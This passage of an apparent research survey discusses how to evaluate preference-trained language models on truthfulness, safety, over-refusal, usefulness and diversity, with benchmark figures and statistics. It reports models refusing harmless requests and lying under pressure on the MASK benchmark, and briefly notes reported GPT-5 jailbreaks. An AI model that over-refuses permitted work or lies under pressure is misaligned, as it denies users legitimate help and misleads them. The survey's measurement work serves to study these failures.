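| Matched model, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Matched model, safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

GPT-5's unsafe answers also tended to be less harmful than o3's. On prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers could cause moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 and o3 differ in many ways besides the training method, so comparing the matched models gives a better estimate of the method's effect.

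All of these measurements come from OpenAI, whose system card for GPT-5 reports the same pattern. After the model's release in August 2025, SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI’s new safety-training method* described several groups of researchers getting past its safeguards. Those reports are consistent with the improvement on ordinary traffic, but they show that the model was still vulnerable to deliberate attacks.

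*ALTSTEER* (2026) applies the idea more cautiously, steering the model to explain its refusals and offer constructive alternatives, without changing which requests it refuses. This could make a mistaken refusal less frustrating, but the user would still not get the answer they asked for.

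## Scoring truthfulness, safety, refusal and helpfulness on the same answers

A model can get a perfect safety score by refusing every request, or a perfect score for answering harmless requests by refusing nothing. Developers can only tell what preference training has changed by scoring each answer on several properties, both before and after training. They also need a rule for choosing between models when one property improves and another gets worse.

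### How bad models pass single tests

This table shows how three deliberately bad models would do on three common tests.

| | Safe answers to harmful requests | Harmless requests answered | Wrong answers to factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Always says "I don't know" | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Always complies | 0% | 100% | Depends on its knowledge |

Each model gets the best possible score on at least one test, and real models can come close to this. In Chen and colleagues' GOAL experiments, the original Llama 2 13B chat model responded safely to 99.8% of harmful prompts but complied with only 20% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench-Hard, a difficult test of over-refusal.

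A score that combines several results can still favour a system that never answers. In the TruthRL experiments, Wei and colleagues calculated truthfulness as the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, so abstentions counted as zero. On MuSiQue, a set of hard questions that need several steps, every method they compared on their two main models scored below zero, with or without retrieved documents. A program that always printed "I don't know" would have scored zero, higher than any of those methods.

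### Choosing the prompts

An evaluation needs at least five groups of prompts, because a good response to one kind of prompt can be a bad response to another.

| Group | Invented example | A successful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | How can I gas my neighbour with cleaning products? | Gives no dangerous help, and ideally offers something safe |
| Harmless but alarming | How do I kill the mould around my sink? | Answers the question |
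| Factual | Which gas do bleach and vinegar give off? | Is correct, or abstains if the model doesn't know |
| Unanswerable or false-premise | How much bleach is left in my bottle? Why does vinegar make bleach safer? | Abstains, or corrects the premise |
| Open-ended | Write a slogan for a poster about kitchen safety. | Is useful, and varies from sample to sample |

Developers already use most of these groups. A system card Anthropic published in February 2026 has separate evaluations for harmful requests, harmless requests, factual questions and false premises, with harder versions of the first two.

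A compliance rate can depend as much on the difficulty of the prompts as on the model. One Llama 2 model complied with 20% of the prompts in OR-Bench-Hard but 75% of the harmless prompts in XSTest. A compliance rate therefore means little without the name of the test, and two checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different points in training) need to answer the same prompts to be compared.

Test size can also distort an average. The five over-refusal tests that Lu and colleagues used for DCR range from 250 prompts in XSTest to 3,269 in PHTest. Pooling the prompts would give PHTest 59% of the weight, so it is better to calculate a rate for each test and average the rates. People wrote the XSTest prompts, but programs generated the PHTest prompts and language models checked them. Some generated prompts may be harmful, so someone should read a sample of the refused ones before counting them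 as over-refusals. Prompts that appeared in training need to be left out or reported separately.

### Labelling every answer

Every answer gets the same four labels, whichever group its prompt came from. In this invented example, the question is whether to clean a sink with bleach and vinegar, and usefulness is scored from 0 to 3.

| Answer | Compliance | Correctness | Harm | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
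| "No. They give off chlorine gas, so use one or the other." | Full | Correct | None | 3 |
| "Be careful with cleaning products." | Partial | Nothing to check | None | 1 |
| "Yes, that works well." | Full | Wrong | Serious | 0 |
| "I don't know." | Abstention | Nothing to check | None | 0 |
| "I can't discuss dangerous chemicals." | Refusal | Nothing to check | None | 0 |

The compliance label records what the model did, and whether that was right depends on the prompt group. Abstention and refusal need separate labels because correcting missing knowledge requires different changes from correcting misjudged risk.

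*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) offers a more detailed scheme for refusals. The scheme records whether the model complied, then its reason for not complying, then features such as whether it declined openly or implicitly. An implicit refusal, such as a change of subject, is easy to mistake for an answer.

Usefulness needs its own label because compliance can rise while answers get worse, as happened with one of the methods compared with DCR.

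A fifth column could record the model's confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that the standard calibration measures need only a confidence score and a correctness label for each answer. An evaluation that already labels correctness can therefore report calibration with little extra work.

### Checking the judges

Labelling thousands of answers by hand is slow, so most evaluations use a keyword filter or a judge model. A keyword filter looks for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". It takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but it misses refusals that are worded differently.

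*A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) compared both methods with human labels on 200 answers from 32 models. The filter used 31 phrases, and the judge was a model trained for SORRY-Bench. The counts in this table are calculated from the published accuracy figures.

| | People | Keyword filter | Trained judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals correctly found | 94 | 53 | 87 |
| Other answers marked as refusals | 0 | 4 | 13 |
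| Resulting refusal rate | 47% | 28.5% | 50% |
| Overall accuracy | | 77.5% | 90.0% |

The filter was usually right when it reported a refusal, but it missed 41 of the 94 refusals, mostly because they were indirect. It would therefore have greatly understated how often these models refused. The two annotators agreed with each other 90.5% of the time, and the trained judge agreed with the human consensus about as often.

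A keyword list can also misclassify a correct answer as a refusal. To estimate how likely a model was to refuse, Lu and colleagues used a set of phrases that includes "No," and "It is not recommended to". Either phrase could begin a good answer to the question about bleach and vinegar.

Judge models also make mistakes, often in one direction. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), a panel of three automatic judges agreed with the human majority on 45 of 50 answers. In all five disagreements, the panel called the answer a refusal and the human majority did not, so the panel's refusal rate was 50% and the human rate was 40%. With only 50 answers, the 95% confidence interval for agreement ran from 78.6% to 95.7%, which is too wide to show whether the panel was mediocre or excellent.

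Annotators can agree on most answers overall but still disagree often about one category. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), two annotators agreed on 95.8% of 500 answers, including 97% of refusals and 79% of compliant answers, but only 49% of partial refusals. Refusals made up 86% of the answers, so a judge that labelled every answer a refusal would have been right that often. Agreement on partial refusals matters for newer models because safe-completion training produces many partial answers.

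The most serious problem in comparing checkpoints is a judge whose error rate differs between them. In *The Alignment Veto*, a 2025 study of how safety training affects cultural knowledge, a small judge model labelled 218,901 answers from 26 models as refusals. The study estimates that 36.5% of them were not refusals. The mistakes were concentrated in two models that tended to give long, hedged and off-topic answers. Correcting the mistakes reduced the apparent effect of safety training on one of these models from 20.5% to 1.9%.

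If the error rates are the same for every model, a refusal rate can be corrected with

true rate = (measured rate − f) / (s − f),

where s is the share of real refusals that the judge detects and f is the share of other answers that it wrongly calls refusals. For the keyword filter above, s is 0.56 and f is 0.04. If the filter reported 20% refusals for a new model, the corrected rate would be about 31%. But this is only valid if the new model words its refusals like the old ones, and preference training can change that wording.

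A sensible check of the judge has at least two people label answers from every checkpoint and prompt group, without knowing which model wrote them. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) recommends the Alternative Annotator Test, a statistical method for deciding whether a model's labels can replace human ones. If the people disagree with each other, the definition of a refusal may need more work than the judge does.

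### Repeated samples and an earlier checkpoint

The evaluations of DCR and GOAL both used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most probable next token. This makes results easier to reproduce, but gives only one answer to each prompt. If a model gives a harmful answer to some prompt 5% of the time, one random sample has a 95% chance of missing the problem, while sixteen samples have a 56% chance of including at least one harmful answer.

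Repeated samples of the open-ended prompts also show how diverse the answers are, both overall and among the successful ones.

Developers should then use the same prompts, sampling settings and judges to test the checkpoint from before preference training. Without this comparison, they may credit or blame preference training for something that SFT did. A good final score can also hide a decline, such as the fall in Olmo 3 Instruct's safety score during DPO. If the base model can follow the prompts, testing it too shows how much SFT changed.

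### Why honesty and accuracy need different tests

A mistake and a lie get the same correctness label, so a test of honesty also needs evidence of what the model represents as true.

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, get this evidence by asking a model about the same fact in separate conversations. For example, they would first ask three times in neutral terms whether it is safe to mix bleach and vinegar, and add two indirect questions to check that the model's answers are consistent. If they are, the answer counts as the model's belief. In another conversation, the model might play a sales agent for a cleaning kit that contains both products, and a customer would ask whether to mix them. A judge model identifies the position each answer takes, and a program compares the positions.

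| Belief when asked neutrally | Statement under pressure | Accuracy | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | Dangerous | Accurate | Honest |
| Dangerous | Safe | Accurate | Lie |
| Safe | Safe | Inaccurate | Honest |
| Safe | Dangerous | Inaccurate | Lie |
| Dangerous | Avoids the question | Accurate | Evasion, not a lie |

Accuracy here depends only on the model's belief. In the fourth row, the model's answer to the customer is true but still counts as a lie by this definition, because it contradicts that belief.

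Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). A developer who used accuracy to measure honesty would have wrongly concluded that the models trained with more computation were more honest.

MASK's main honesty score is the share of examples on which the model did not lie, so a model can score well by having no consistent beliefs.

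| | Honest | Lied | Evaded or had no clear belief | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% | 82.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9% | 13.1% | 73.0% | 23.0% |

The very small Llama model lied least of all the models tested, so its honesty score is 86.9%, compared with 73.4% for Claude. Counting only the examples on which each model was either honest or lied, Claude was honest in 64% and Llama in 51%. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* explains that the standard scoring treats inconsistent beliefs as "not a lie" for honesty and as wrong for accuracy. Ren and colleagues therefore offer a normalised score that leaves out examples without a belief. The replication preview also notes that 274 of the 1,000 public examples skip the belief questions because the prompt supplies the facts. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives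 both scores, with confidence intervals.

Ren and colleagues also ran each pressure prompt ten times and counted a model as lying on a prompt if it lied in any run. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate rose from 26.6% on a single run to 42.1%. If every prompt had a 26.6% chance of producing a lie on each run, the rate would have reached about 95%, so most of the lies came from a limited set of prompts that produced them repeatedly.

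Later work has tried to make the comparison between belief and statement more reliable. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, collected about 200,000 labelled examples in 12 settings, some of them from MASK. They also challenged the model with questions such as "Are you sure?" to see whether it would persist. When GPT-5 reviewed the suspected lies with full information about the facts, about 25% of the labels changed. Many of the original sycophancy labels had relied on the model changing its answer after a hint, but some answers change at random. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) reduces this noise by asking both the neutral and the pressured question three times and taking the majority answer to each.

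That study also shows why an honesty test needs a usefulness label. One trained model had a low lie rate, but 32% of its reasoning under pressure never finished, and about 10% of its replies answered a question it had invented.

Lying remains hard to define. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that a model playing a press officer may hold different beliefs in that role, in which case contradicting its neutral answer need not be a lie. It is also unclear whether a model is lying when it continues a user's draft that contains a false claim. In *Just Ask Jev* (2026), such drafts accounted for 11 of a lie detector's 13 false alarms on MASK's continuation tasks. They counted as false alarms because the reference judge had decided that the model was not committing itself to the claim.

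MASK also counts only explicit falsehoods, so it misses paltering. But according to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), the six scenarios in Liars' Bench, a later dataset, include strategic omission and evasion through irrelevant truths.

Because of these differences, evaluations should report honesty and accuracy side by side as separate results. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports factual errors, false premises and MASK separately. MASK needs several model calls per example, but developers can use the public version in Inspect Evals, a collection of ready-made tests.

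### What separate averages hide

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 90 are truthful, 90 are safe and 90 are helpful. If the same ten answers fail on all three properties, the other 90 are truthful, safe and helpful. If a different ten fail on each property, only 70 answers meet all three, even though the three averages are the same.

In general, if the success rates for k properties are p₁ to p_k, the joint success rate, J, lies between

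max(0, p₁ + … + p_k − (k − 1)) ≤ J ≤ the smallest of p₁ to p_k.

The rate is at its lower limit when the failures overlap as little as possible, and at its upper limit when they overlap as much as possible. If the failures were independent, the rate in the example would be 0.9³, or about 73%. Adding a fourth property with a 90% success rate would reduce the lower limit to 60%.

The joint rate can't be calculated from the averages. It has to be counted answer by answer, which is impossible if truthfulness and safety are measured on different prompts. This is the main reason to put all the labels on the same answers.

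The joint rate counts a slightly unhelpful answer and a dangerous one as equal failures, so evaluators should report it alongside the separate rates. They also need to define success for each prompt group. For example, a refusal with useful safety advice can succeed on a harmful request but would fail on a harmless one.

### Errors among answered questions

When a model abstains on some questions, its error rate can mean the number of wrong answers divided by all the questions, or only by those it tried to answer. The two rates can differ widely, as they do in Wei and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-7B on MuSiQue without retrieved documents.

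| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong, among answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 7.9% | 76.7% | 15.4% | 91% |
| R-Tuning | 1.4% | 2.1% | 96.5% | 60% |
| TruthRL | 3.6% | 5.3% | 91.1% | 60% |

R-Tuning gave wrong answers to only 2.1% of the questions, but it answered just 3.5% of them, so most of its answers were wrong. TruthRL made more than twice as many errors, but it also gave more than twice as many correct answers, and its answers were just as reliable.

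A report should give the rate of false answers over all questions, so that developers know how often users will receive one, and the rate among answered questions, so that users know how far to trust an answer. It should also give the abstention rate. If it includes a single score, the penalty for errors should match the confidence threshold below which the model is supposed to abstain.

### What 500 prompts can show

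A success rate measured on a sample of prompts has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the rate and n is the number of prompts. At a rate of 90% on 500 prompts, this is √(0.9 × 0.1/500), or 1.3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is about twice that in each direction, from 87.4% to 92.6%. At a rate of 50%, the standard error is 2.2 points. Halving it takes four times as many prompts.

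Sixteen answers to each of 500 prompts provide less information than one answer to each of 8,000 prompts, because answers to the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together. The safe method is to calculate a success rate for each prompt and treat those 500 rates as the data. More answers per prompt make each rate more precise, but only more prompts reduce the uncertainty that comes from which prompts happened to be in the test.

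The formula fails for rare events. If a model gives no harmful answers to 500 prompts, the standard error is zero, but the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, or 3/500, at 95% confidence. With millions of users, that rate would produce many harmful answers.

Comparing two checkpoints on the same prompts gives a more precise result than comparing two separate samples. Suppose a model succeeds on 450 of 500 prompts before preference training and on 435 afterwards, a fall of 3 points. Treated as separate samples, the difference has a standard error of 2.0 points, so the fall could be due to chance. But suppose the individual prompts show that 20 successes became failures and 5 failures became successes. The standard error of the paired difference is

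√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n,

where b and c are the numbers of prompts that changed in each direction. With b = 20 and c = 5, it is 1.0 point, and the 95% interval for the fall is 1.1 to 4.9 points. The same data would give a p-value of about 0.004 in an exact McNemar test, which asks whether a split as uneven as 20 to 5 would be likely if changes in both directions were equally common. The more prompts change in both directions, the less certain the difference becomes.

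### Choosing between checkpoints

Once the scores are in, a developer has to decide which checkpoint to use. All the figures in this table are invented.

| Invented checkpoint | Truthful | Safe on harmful prompts | Answers harmless prompts | Useful | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 78% | 88% | 84% | 60% | 77.5% |
| A | 76% | 86% | 97% | 89% | 87.0% |
| B | 82% | 96% | 82% | 70% | 82.5% |
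| C | 80% | 90% | 88% | 74% | 83.0% |

A has the highest average when all measures are weighted equally. If the developer requires at least 95% for safety and 80% for truthfulness and harmless prompts, only B qualifies. In a Pareto comparison, one model beats another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Only C beats the model before preference training in this way, since A is less truthful and less safe than that model, and B answers fewer harmless prompts. None of A, B and C beats either of the others.

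A weighted average always produces a ranking and takes account of the size of each gain and loss. It works well when the differences are small and the developer would accept a loss on one measure for a gain on another. But it also lets a large gain offset a loss that nobody would accept. A has the highest average although preference training made it less truthful and less safe. If the other measures shared the remaining weight equally, safety would need about 48% of the total weight before B overtook A.

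Minimum requirements suit harms that no amount of usefulness can justify. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Safety Game*, apply this idea to individual answers. Their method scores several candidate answers for helpfulness and risk, then chooses the most helpful mix whose risk stays within a limit. If nothing qualifies, it gives a safe fallback answer. In their example, a user asks how to create a strong chemical reaction at home. Recommending ammonia and bleach is informative but dangerous, while baking soda and vinegar gives the user something safe to try. Similarly, a developer whose new checkpoints all miss the minimum can keep the existing model.

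The result can depend heavily on where the minimum requirements are set. If the safety requirement were 90%, both B and C would pass, and C would win on usefulness. At 97%, none would pass. Minimum requirements also ignore improvements above the minimum, so evaluators need another rule to choose among the models that qualify.

A Pareto comparison requires no weights or limits, and it is the most direct way to detect a gain in one property that hides a loss in another. But it treats a loss of 0.1 points the same as a loss of 20, and a model can pass by improving on its predecessor without being good enough, such as C, which is unsafe on one harmful prompt in ten.

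When deciding whether to release a model, it makes sense to start with minimum requirements for the most serious harms, then use a Pareto comparison to find any losses since the earlier checkpoint, and use weights only for the choices that remain. Sampling error matters at each step. If each rate comes from 500 prompts, C's 2-point gain in truthfulness could be due to chance unless the paired results show otherwise. B meets the 95% safety requirement with 480 safe answers, but would have failed with six fewer. Developers should therefore set the limits and decide how to treat results this close to them before seeing the scores.

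## What evaluations on several properties at once have found

Few published evaluations test the same model before and after preference training on more than two or three properties. In one that did, PPO, DPO and two related methods all made a small model much safer, but none improved every property. DPO's answers were among the most accurate and the longest. Broader test suites and companies' own reports cover more kinds of behaviour, but they usually measure each on different prompts and leave out how varied a model's answers are.

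### Four training methods on the same data

Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, compared PPO and DPO with two newer methods, Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) and odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO). KTO learns from single answers labelled desirable or undesirable, so it needs no pairs of answers. ORPO adds to the SFT loss a term that favours the preferred answer, and it uses no reference model. Janiak and colleagues presented the work in March 2026 at the student research workshop of EACL, a European computational linguistics conference.

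Each method started with LLaMA-7B, an open model from 2023, that had already been through SFT on general instructions, and trained it further on about 9,700 general examples and 10,800 safety examples. The comparison also included best-of-16 selection from the SFT model's answers, using PPO's reward model.

The general test prompts came from AlpacaFarm, which also supplied the general training data, and from AlpacaEval and Sequential Instructions, which were not used in training. A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, compared each answer with a reference answer. The factuality score is the share of answers it judged at least as good as the reference in accuracy and completeness, and the conciseness score is the share it judged at least as concise. The last column is the average embedding distance among 16 answers to each prompt. All figures are for a sampling temperature of 1.

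| | Factuality, AlpacaFarm | Factuality, AlpacaEval | Factuality, Sequential | Conciseness, AlpacaEval | False refusals, AlpacaEval | Embedding distance, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 74.0% | 60.5% | 75.8% | 48.7% | 1.4% | 0.288 |
| DPO | 76.5% | 66.2% | 85.0% | 25.6% | 2.2% | 0.261 |
| KTO | 79.7% | 66.9% | 85.8% | 31.9% | 0.9% | 0.195 |
| PPO | 77.6% | 58.9% | 75.4% | 56.1% | 5.2% | 0.302 |
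| ORPO | 77.6% | 62.1% | 81.1% | 44.1% | 1.7% | 0.308 |

DPO and KTO scored highest on factuality when the prompts were unfamiliar. They beat the SFT model by about 6 points on AlpacaEval and 9 to 10 points on Sequential Instructions, while PPO did no better than SFT on either. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, which gives each rate a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the difference between DPO and KTO there could be due to chance. DPO's lead over SFT on AlpacaFarm could also be due to chance.

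The gains in factuality came with longer answers. DPO lowered the conciseness score by 18 to 28 points across the three sets. PPO raised it on two of them and lowered it by 3 points on the third.

### Safety on familiar and unfamiliar requests

Janiak and colleagues tested harmful requests using held-out prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, the source of the safety training data, and prompts from two unfamiliar sets, BeaverTails and DataAdvisor. The table shows how often each model gave a harmful answer. The last column gives a proactivity score, which measures whether refusals also explain the danger or offer a safe alternative.

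| | Harmful answers, PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmful answers, BeaverTails | Harmful answers, DataAdvisor | Proactivity, BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 19.5% | 58.1% | 91.3% | 9.9% |
| Best-of-16 | 8.0% | 45.3% | 73.9% | 20.2% |
| ORPO | 8.5% | 41.6% | 45.8% | 22.7% |
| KTO | 4.0% | 28.6% | 34.3% | 36.8% |
| PPO | 5.2% | 17.9% | 2.0% | 46.1% |
| DPO | 1.5% | 11.0% | 2.4% | 63.2% |

All four methods looked fairly safe on prompts like the training data, but only DPO and PPO stayed safe on both unfamiliar sets. KTO was slightly safer than PPO on the familiar prompts but 17 times as likely to give a harmful answer on DataAdvisor, one of the unfamiliar sets, which a test using only familiar prompts would have missed.

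The SFT model had seen no safety examples, so the gap between it and the other models reflects the new data as well as the training method. Comparisons among DPO, PPO, KTO and ORPO are fairer because all four used the same data, but their learning rates and penalties differed, so other settings could change the ranking.

DPO succeeded here, but in the SORRY-Bench experiment it made models refuse less often. The training pairs can explain the difference. Janiak and colleagues chose safety examples with one safe and one unsafe answer, while most of the SORRY-Bench pairs contained two refusals, and such pairs are prone to likelihood displacement.

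Best-of-16 used the same reward model as PPO but still answered 73.9% of the DataAdvisor requests harmfully. The SFT model answered 8.7% of these requests safely. If each request had an 8.7% chance of a safe answer, 16 samples would include at least one safe answer for 77% of requests, but best-of-16 chose a safe answer for only 26%. Either the SFT model almost never answered some requests safely, or the reward model scored harmful answers above safe ones. PPO could avoid the first problem because it changes the model's weights, which makes safe answers more common.

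### What the tests could miss

The false refusal rates come from ordinary instructions rather than harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so they are weak evidence about over-refusal. Even so, the PPO model refused 5.2% of AlpacaEval prompts, almost four times the SFT model's rate. This was after Janiak and colleagues had capped its KL divergence from the reference model at 6, because false refusals rose steeply above that.

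Their combined safety score averages three measures: harmlessness, avoiding harmful answers, and avoiding false refusals. The first two are nearly the same, so harm counts for about two-thirds of the score. A model that refused everything would get 0.67, more than the 0.51 that best-of-16 got on DataAdvisor. A model that complied with everything would get about 0.33 for never refusing a harmless request. The separate error rates in the tables above are more informative than the combined score.

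Janiak and colleagues also report a generalisation gap, which is the score on familiar prompts minus the score on unfamiliar ones. A small gap can mean that a model was already doing badly on the familiar prompts. For conciseness, KTO and the SFT model both scored 52.9% on Reddit summaries, which were the unfamiliar prompts. KTO's gap of −0.13 makes it look much better at adapting than the SFT model, whose gap was 0.08, but KTO's gap was negative only because it had scored 40.1% on the familiar prompts.

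The judge is another source of uncertainty. Experts labelled 1,920 answers using the same criteria, and agreed with the judge on 98.4% of safety labels and 84.8% of proactivity labels. But two of the four worked examples in the judge's instructions appear to be mislabelled. In one, an answer that derives the word "dish" from a word for grass is labelled more factual than one that denies the connection. In the other, a refusal that offers advice on preventing theft is labelled less proactive than a bare refusal. The high agreement suggests that these examples mostly didn't distort the judge's labels, at least for safety and proactivity.

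The judge, Llama 3.1 70B, also wrote the reference answers for the two unfamiliar safety sets, and people then corrected those answers. It may have favoured references in its own style, and the references for DataAdvisor were unusually detailed and helpful. Part of the fall in proactivity on unfamiliar requests may therefore come from references that were harder to beat.

### A small effect on diversity

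Janiak and colleagues report that every method except ORPO made answers less diverse than the SFT model's. Their figures support this for DPO and KTO. On the four general sets, which include the Reddit summaries, DPO lowered the embedding distance by 2 to 11% and KTO lowered it by 4 to 32%. But PPO raised the distance on two of the four sets, so its effect has no clear direction.

DPO's effect here is much smaller than in Olmo 3's Instruct model, where the DPO stage removed 37% of the variety left after SFT. DPO therefore doesn't always cause a large loss of variety. The two studies used different models, data and prompts, so we can't tell from them which of these differences matters most.

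Temperature affected diversity far more than the training method did. Raising it from 0.1 to 1 increased DPO's embedding distance on AlpacaFarm from 0.069 to 0.246, while its factuality score fell only from 77.9% to 76.5%. Janiak and colleagues suggest that accuracy was stable because preference training makes models overconfident, which would reduce the effect of temperature. That explanation is doubtful, because temperature did change the answers, and because the accuracy of the SFT model, which had no preference training, also fell by at most about 2 points on the three general sets.

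### Whether DPO harms honesty

These results are evidence against the claim that DPO generally makes models less truthful. DPO raised the factuality score on both unfamiliar sets and also made the model much safer. Truthfulness and refusal can therefore improve together. In Mahmoud and colleagues' steering experiments, by contrast, accuracy rose as refusals fell sharply.

Some of DPO's gain may be in completeness, since the judge was asked to consider completeness as well as accuracy, and the two methods with the highest factuality scores also wrote the least concise answers. DPO made little difference on a narrower test, in which a separate classifier checked summaries of Reddit posts for claims that the original post did not support. All four methods scored between 80.5% and 81.2%. At the lower temperature, DPO scored 82.8% and the SFT model 83.0%.

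The experiment provides little evidence about honesty. It did not measure what the models internally represented as true, how well calibrated they were, or whether they abstained when they lacked knowledge. The tests also did not include users who insisted on a false belief, so a model could do well on all of them and still give in to such users, as Olmo 3 did more often after DPO in Blank and colleagues' experiments. DPO's effect on truthfulness appears to depend on the data and the task, and a good factuality score cannot rule out a loss of honesty.

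### A score that penalises one-sided success

Janiak and colleagues measured factuality on harmless prompts and safety on harmful ones, so they could not count how many answers were both accurate and safe. *Can Large Language Models Make Everyone Happy?* (Naseem, Kashyap and colleagues, 2026) scores each answer on several properties at once. Its benchmark, MisAlign-Profile, tests for trade-offs among safety, human values and cultural norms.

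The dataset has about 382,000 prompts on 112 topics, each with one aligned and one misaligned stored answer. A judge model gives an answer one point each for safety, values and culture. Only an answer with all three points counts as aligned, so the share of aligned answers is a joint success rate. One example answer recommends that companies monitor everything their employees do online, regardless of privacy. It passes on safety and culture but fails on values, so the judge marks it as misaligned.

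The final score combines two rates. Coverage is the share of misaligned cases that the judge marks as misaligned, and the false failure rate (FFR) is the share of aligned cases that it wrongly marks that way. The alignment score is their harmonic mean, after turning the FFR into a success rate:

alignment score = 2 × coverage × (1 − FFR) / (coverage + 1 − FFR).

A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs. The table shows the harmonic mean for TrinityX, a model trained to be helpful, harmless and honest, and for a version trained further on safety alone. The last row is a hypothetical extreme case.

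| | Coverage | False failure rate | Ordinary average | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrinityX | 83.4% | 16.1% | 84% | 84% |
| TrinityX, trained further on safety | 97.2% | 57.9% | 70% | 59% |
| Every case marked as misaligned | 100% | 100% | 50% | 0% |

The safety version has higher coverage but a much lower published score (61.4%, compared with 83.9%), because more than half of the aligned cases failed. Both published scores are slightly higher than the formula gives.

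The design penalises one-sided success, but it is unclear what the two rates measure. Naseem and colleagues adapted them from research on evaluating automated judges, where coverage is the share of bad answers that a judge catches. In MisAlign-Profile, the tested model writes a new answer, and the formula compares the judge's verdict on that answer with a label from the stored answers, although every prompt has both a good and a bad stored answer. If the formula is taken literally, a model gets high coverage when its own answers fail, yet the benchmark treats high coverage as good.

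This also weakens the finding that safety training made the models too conservative. A false failure is any answer that breaks at least one of the three requirements, so it need not be a refusal. Naseem and colleagues report overall trade-offs of 12 to 34%, and the upper figure also appears to be a false failure rate. Three annotators checked 300 examples, but only for whether a model had classified the type of error correctly. Nobody compared the judge's verdicts on safety, values and culture with human ones.

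The benchmark also does not isolate the effect of preference training. The specialised versions had further training on datasets about a single property, and the baseline, supposedly without alignment training, includes a version of Phi-3 already tuned to follow instructions.

### From HELM to safety suites

Researchers were applying several measures to the same answers before most current safety tests existed. Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM), published by Stanford researchers in 2022, applied up to seven measures (accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency) to each of 16 core tasks. Measuring robustness and fairness also required altered versions of the prompts. The core tasks did not test whether a model refuses harmful requests.

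TrustLLM (2024) evaluated models' truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and machine ethics on more than 30 datasets. It warned that some models had become less useful because they refused harmless prompts. HELM Safety, which the Stanford group released later that year, combines five existing tests, including HarmBench for harmful requests and XSTest for over-refusal.

| Evaluation | Measured on the same answers | Measured on separate prompts |
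|---|---|---|
| HELM, core tasks | Accuracy, calibration, bias, toxicity | Parts of robustness and fairness |
| TrustLLM | Few of the main properties | Truthfulness, safety, fairness, privacy |
| HELM Safety | Few of the main properties | Harmful compliance, over-refusal, social bias |
| Janiak and colleagues | Factuality, conciseness and false refusals; or harm and proactivity | Factuality and safety |
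| Naseem and colleagues | Safety, values, culture | None of the three |

Some comparisons need separate prompts because a request cannot be both harmful and harmless, but an evaluation suite can still check every answer for both false claims and harm.

### What system cards report

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, is the developer's own report on the models' abilities and risks. It reports tests on both harmful and harmless requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards, and the figures below exclude the extra filters that Anthropic uses in its products. The table compares each model with and without the system prompt (standing instructions) of Anthropic's chat service, claude.ai.

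| | Harmful help, no system prompt | Harmful help, claude.ai | Over-refusal, no system prompt | Over-refusal, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.80% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.46% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 had the lowest over-refusal rate and the highest rate of harmful help. Adding the prompt cut harmful help to about a tenth, but the model refused a few more harmless requests. The other three models also gave less harmful help and refused more harmless requests with the prompt. None of the models was trained between the two conditions, so instructions alone can produce this trade-off.

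Many of the answers counted as harmful were partial. In one case, the model refused to give the dose of a drug but described in detail how to inject it more safely. Anthropic grades such answers strictly, and some of the answers discouraged drug use. A different rule for partial answers could therefore change the rate considerably.

Filters can also block requests that the model itself would answer. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) said that the model's safeguards sometimes caught harmless requests, and triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, Anthropic's own apps passed flagged prompts to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, while its API returned a refusal unless the tester had enabled the same fallback. An outside tester could therefore mistake a filter's block for the model's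 over-refusal, or credit Fable 5 with an answer from Opus 4.8.

The Fable 5.1 card covers most of the other properties, but with different tests:

| Property | Test | Result for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Factual error and abstention | Questions on 41 topics, answered from memory | More right and more wrong answers than Mythos 5, with fewer abstentions |
| Honesty under pressure | MASK | Lower than other Claude models since April 2026 |
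| Sycophancy | Automated audit of conversations | Lower than in earlier models |
| Diversity | No section | None |

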